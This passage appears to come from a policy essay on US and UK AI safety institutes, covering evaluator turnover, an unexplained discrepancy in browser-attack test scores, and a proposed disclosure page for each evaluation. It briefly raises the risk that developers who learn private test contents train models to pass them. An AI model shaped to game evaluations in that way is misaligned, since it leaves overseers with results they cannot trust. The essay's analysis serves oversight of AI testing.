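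Developers credit one of the two offices far more often than the other, and closeness to political leaders doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. But both offices have ties to the top of government, and both hire from the field they test. Money and staff numbers probably account for more of the difference than where the staff came from.

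### Knowledge that leaves with people

The American institute has coped better with departures than its turnover of directors would suggest. It released the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, a week after the model came out and three days after the department confirmed Fall's resignation. Its GLM-5.2 report included results from tests it had used on DeepSeek in 2025, so its newer scores can be compared with the older ones. Writing methods down also helps, and the institute has drafted guidance on automated tests and on uplift. The public can comment on the uplift draft until 22 February 2027.

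The GLM-5.2 report gives the model a score of 21.4% on the browser attack test, but the Kimi K3 page gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on what appears to be the same test and doesn't explain the difference. The institute may have changed the settings, but a newcomer would have to ask someone who remembers.

Private tests are the most vulnerable to this movement. An evaluator who leaves for a developer knows what the tests contain, and a developer with that knowledge could train its next model to pass them. The institute would then lose the use of the tests as well as a colleague.

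### What the institute could disclose

A US rule for credit rating agencies would also suit AI testing. Since 2010, the law has required agencies to disclose when an analyst moves to a company the analyst helped rate, and to review the earlier ratings. Cornaggia and colleagues could measure inflation in the ratings because of these disclosures.

Disclosure by the institute wouldn't cover private evaluators. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund them, since companies now run their own safety tests or choose who does. Such a body could ask METR and others for the same information. For the institute, most of it would fit on a page attached to each evaluation, and very little would need to be secret:

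- **People:** who designed and graded the test, where they worked in the previous two years, and who pays any guests, fellows or part-time advisers among them.
- **Recusals and waivers:** which company each one covers, and the date it began.
- **Departures:** which models an evaluator tested in the year before joining a developer, and whether a colleague has rechecked those tests.
- **Effort:** how many hours and attempts each developer's model got, and which result the testers had agreed in advance to treat as dangerous.
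- **Changes:** what the developer or the White House asked the institute to alter before publication.
- **Unpublished work:** how many evaluations the institute has finished but not released, who decided to withhold them, and why.
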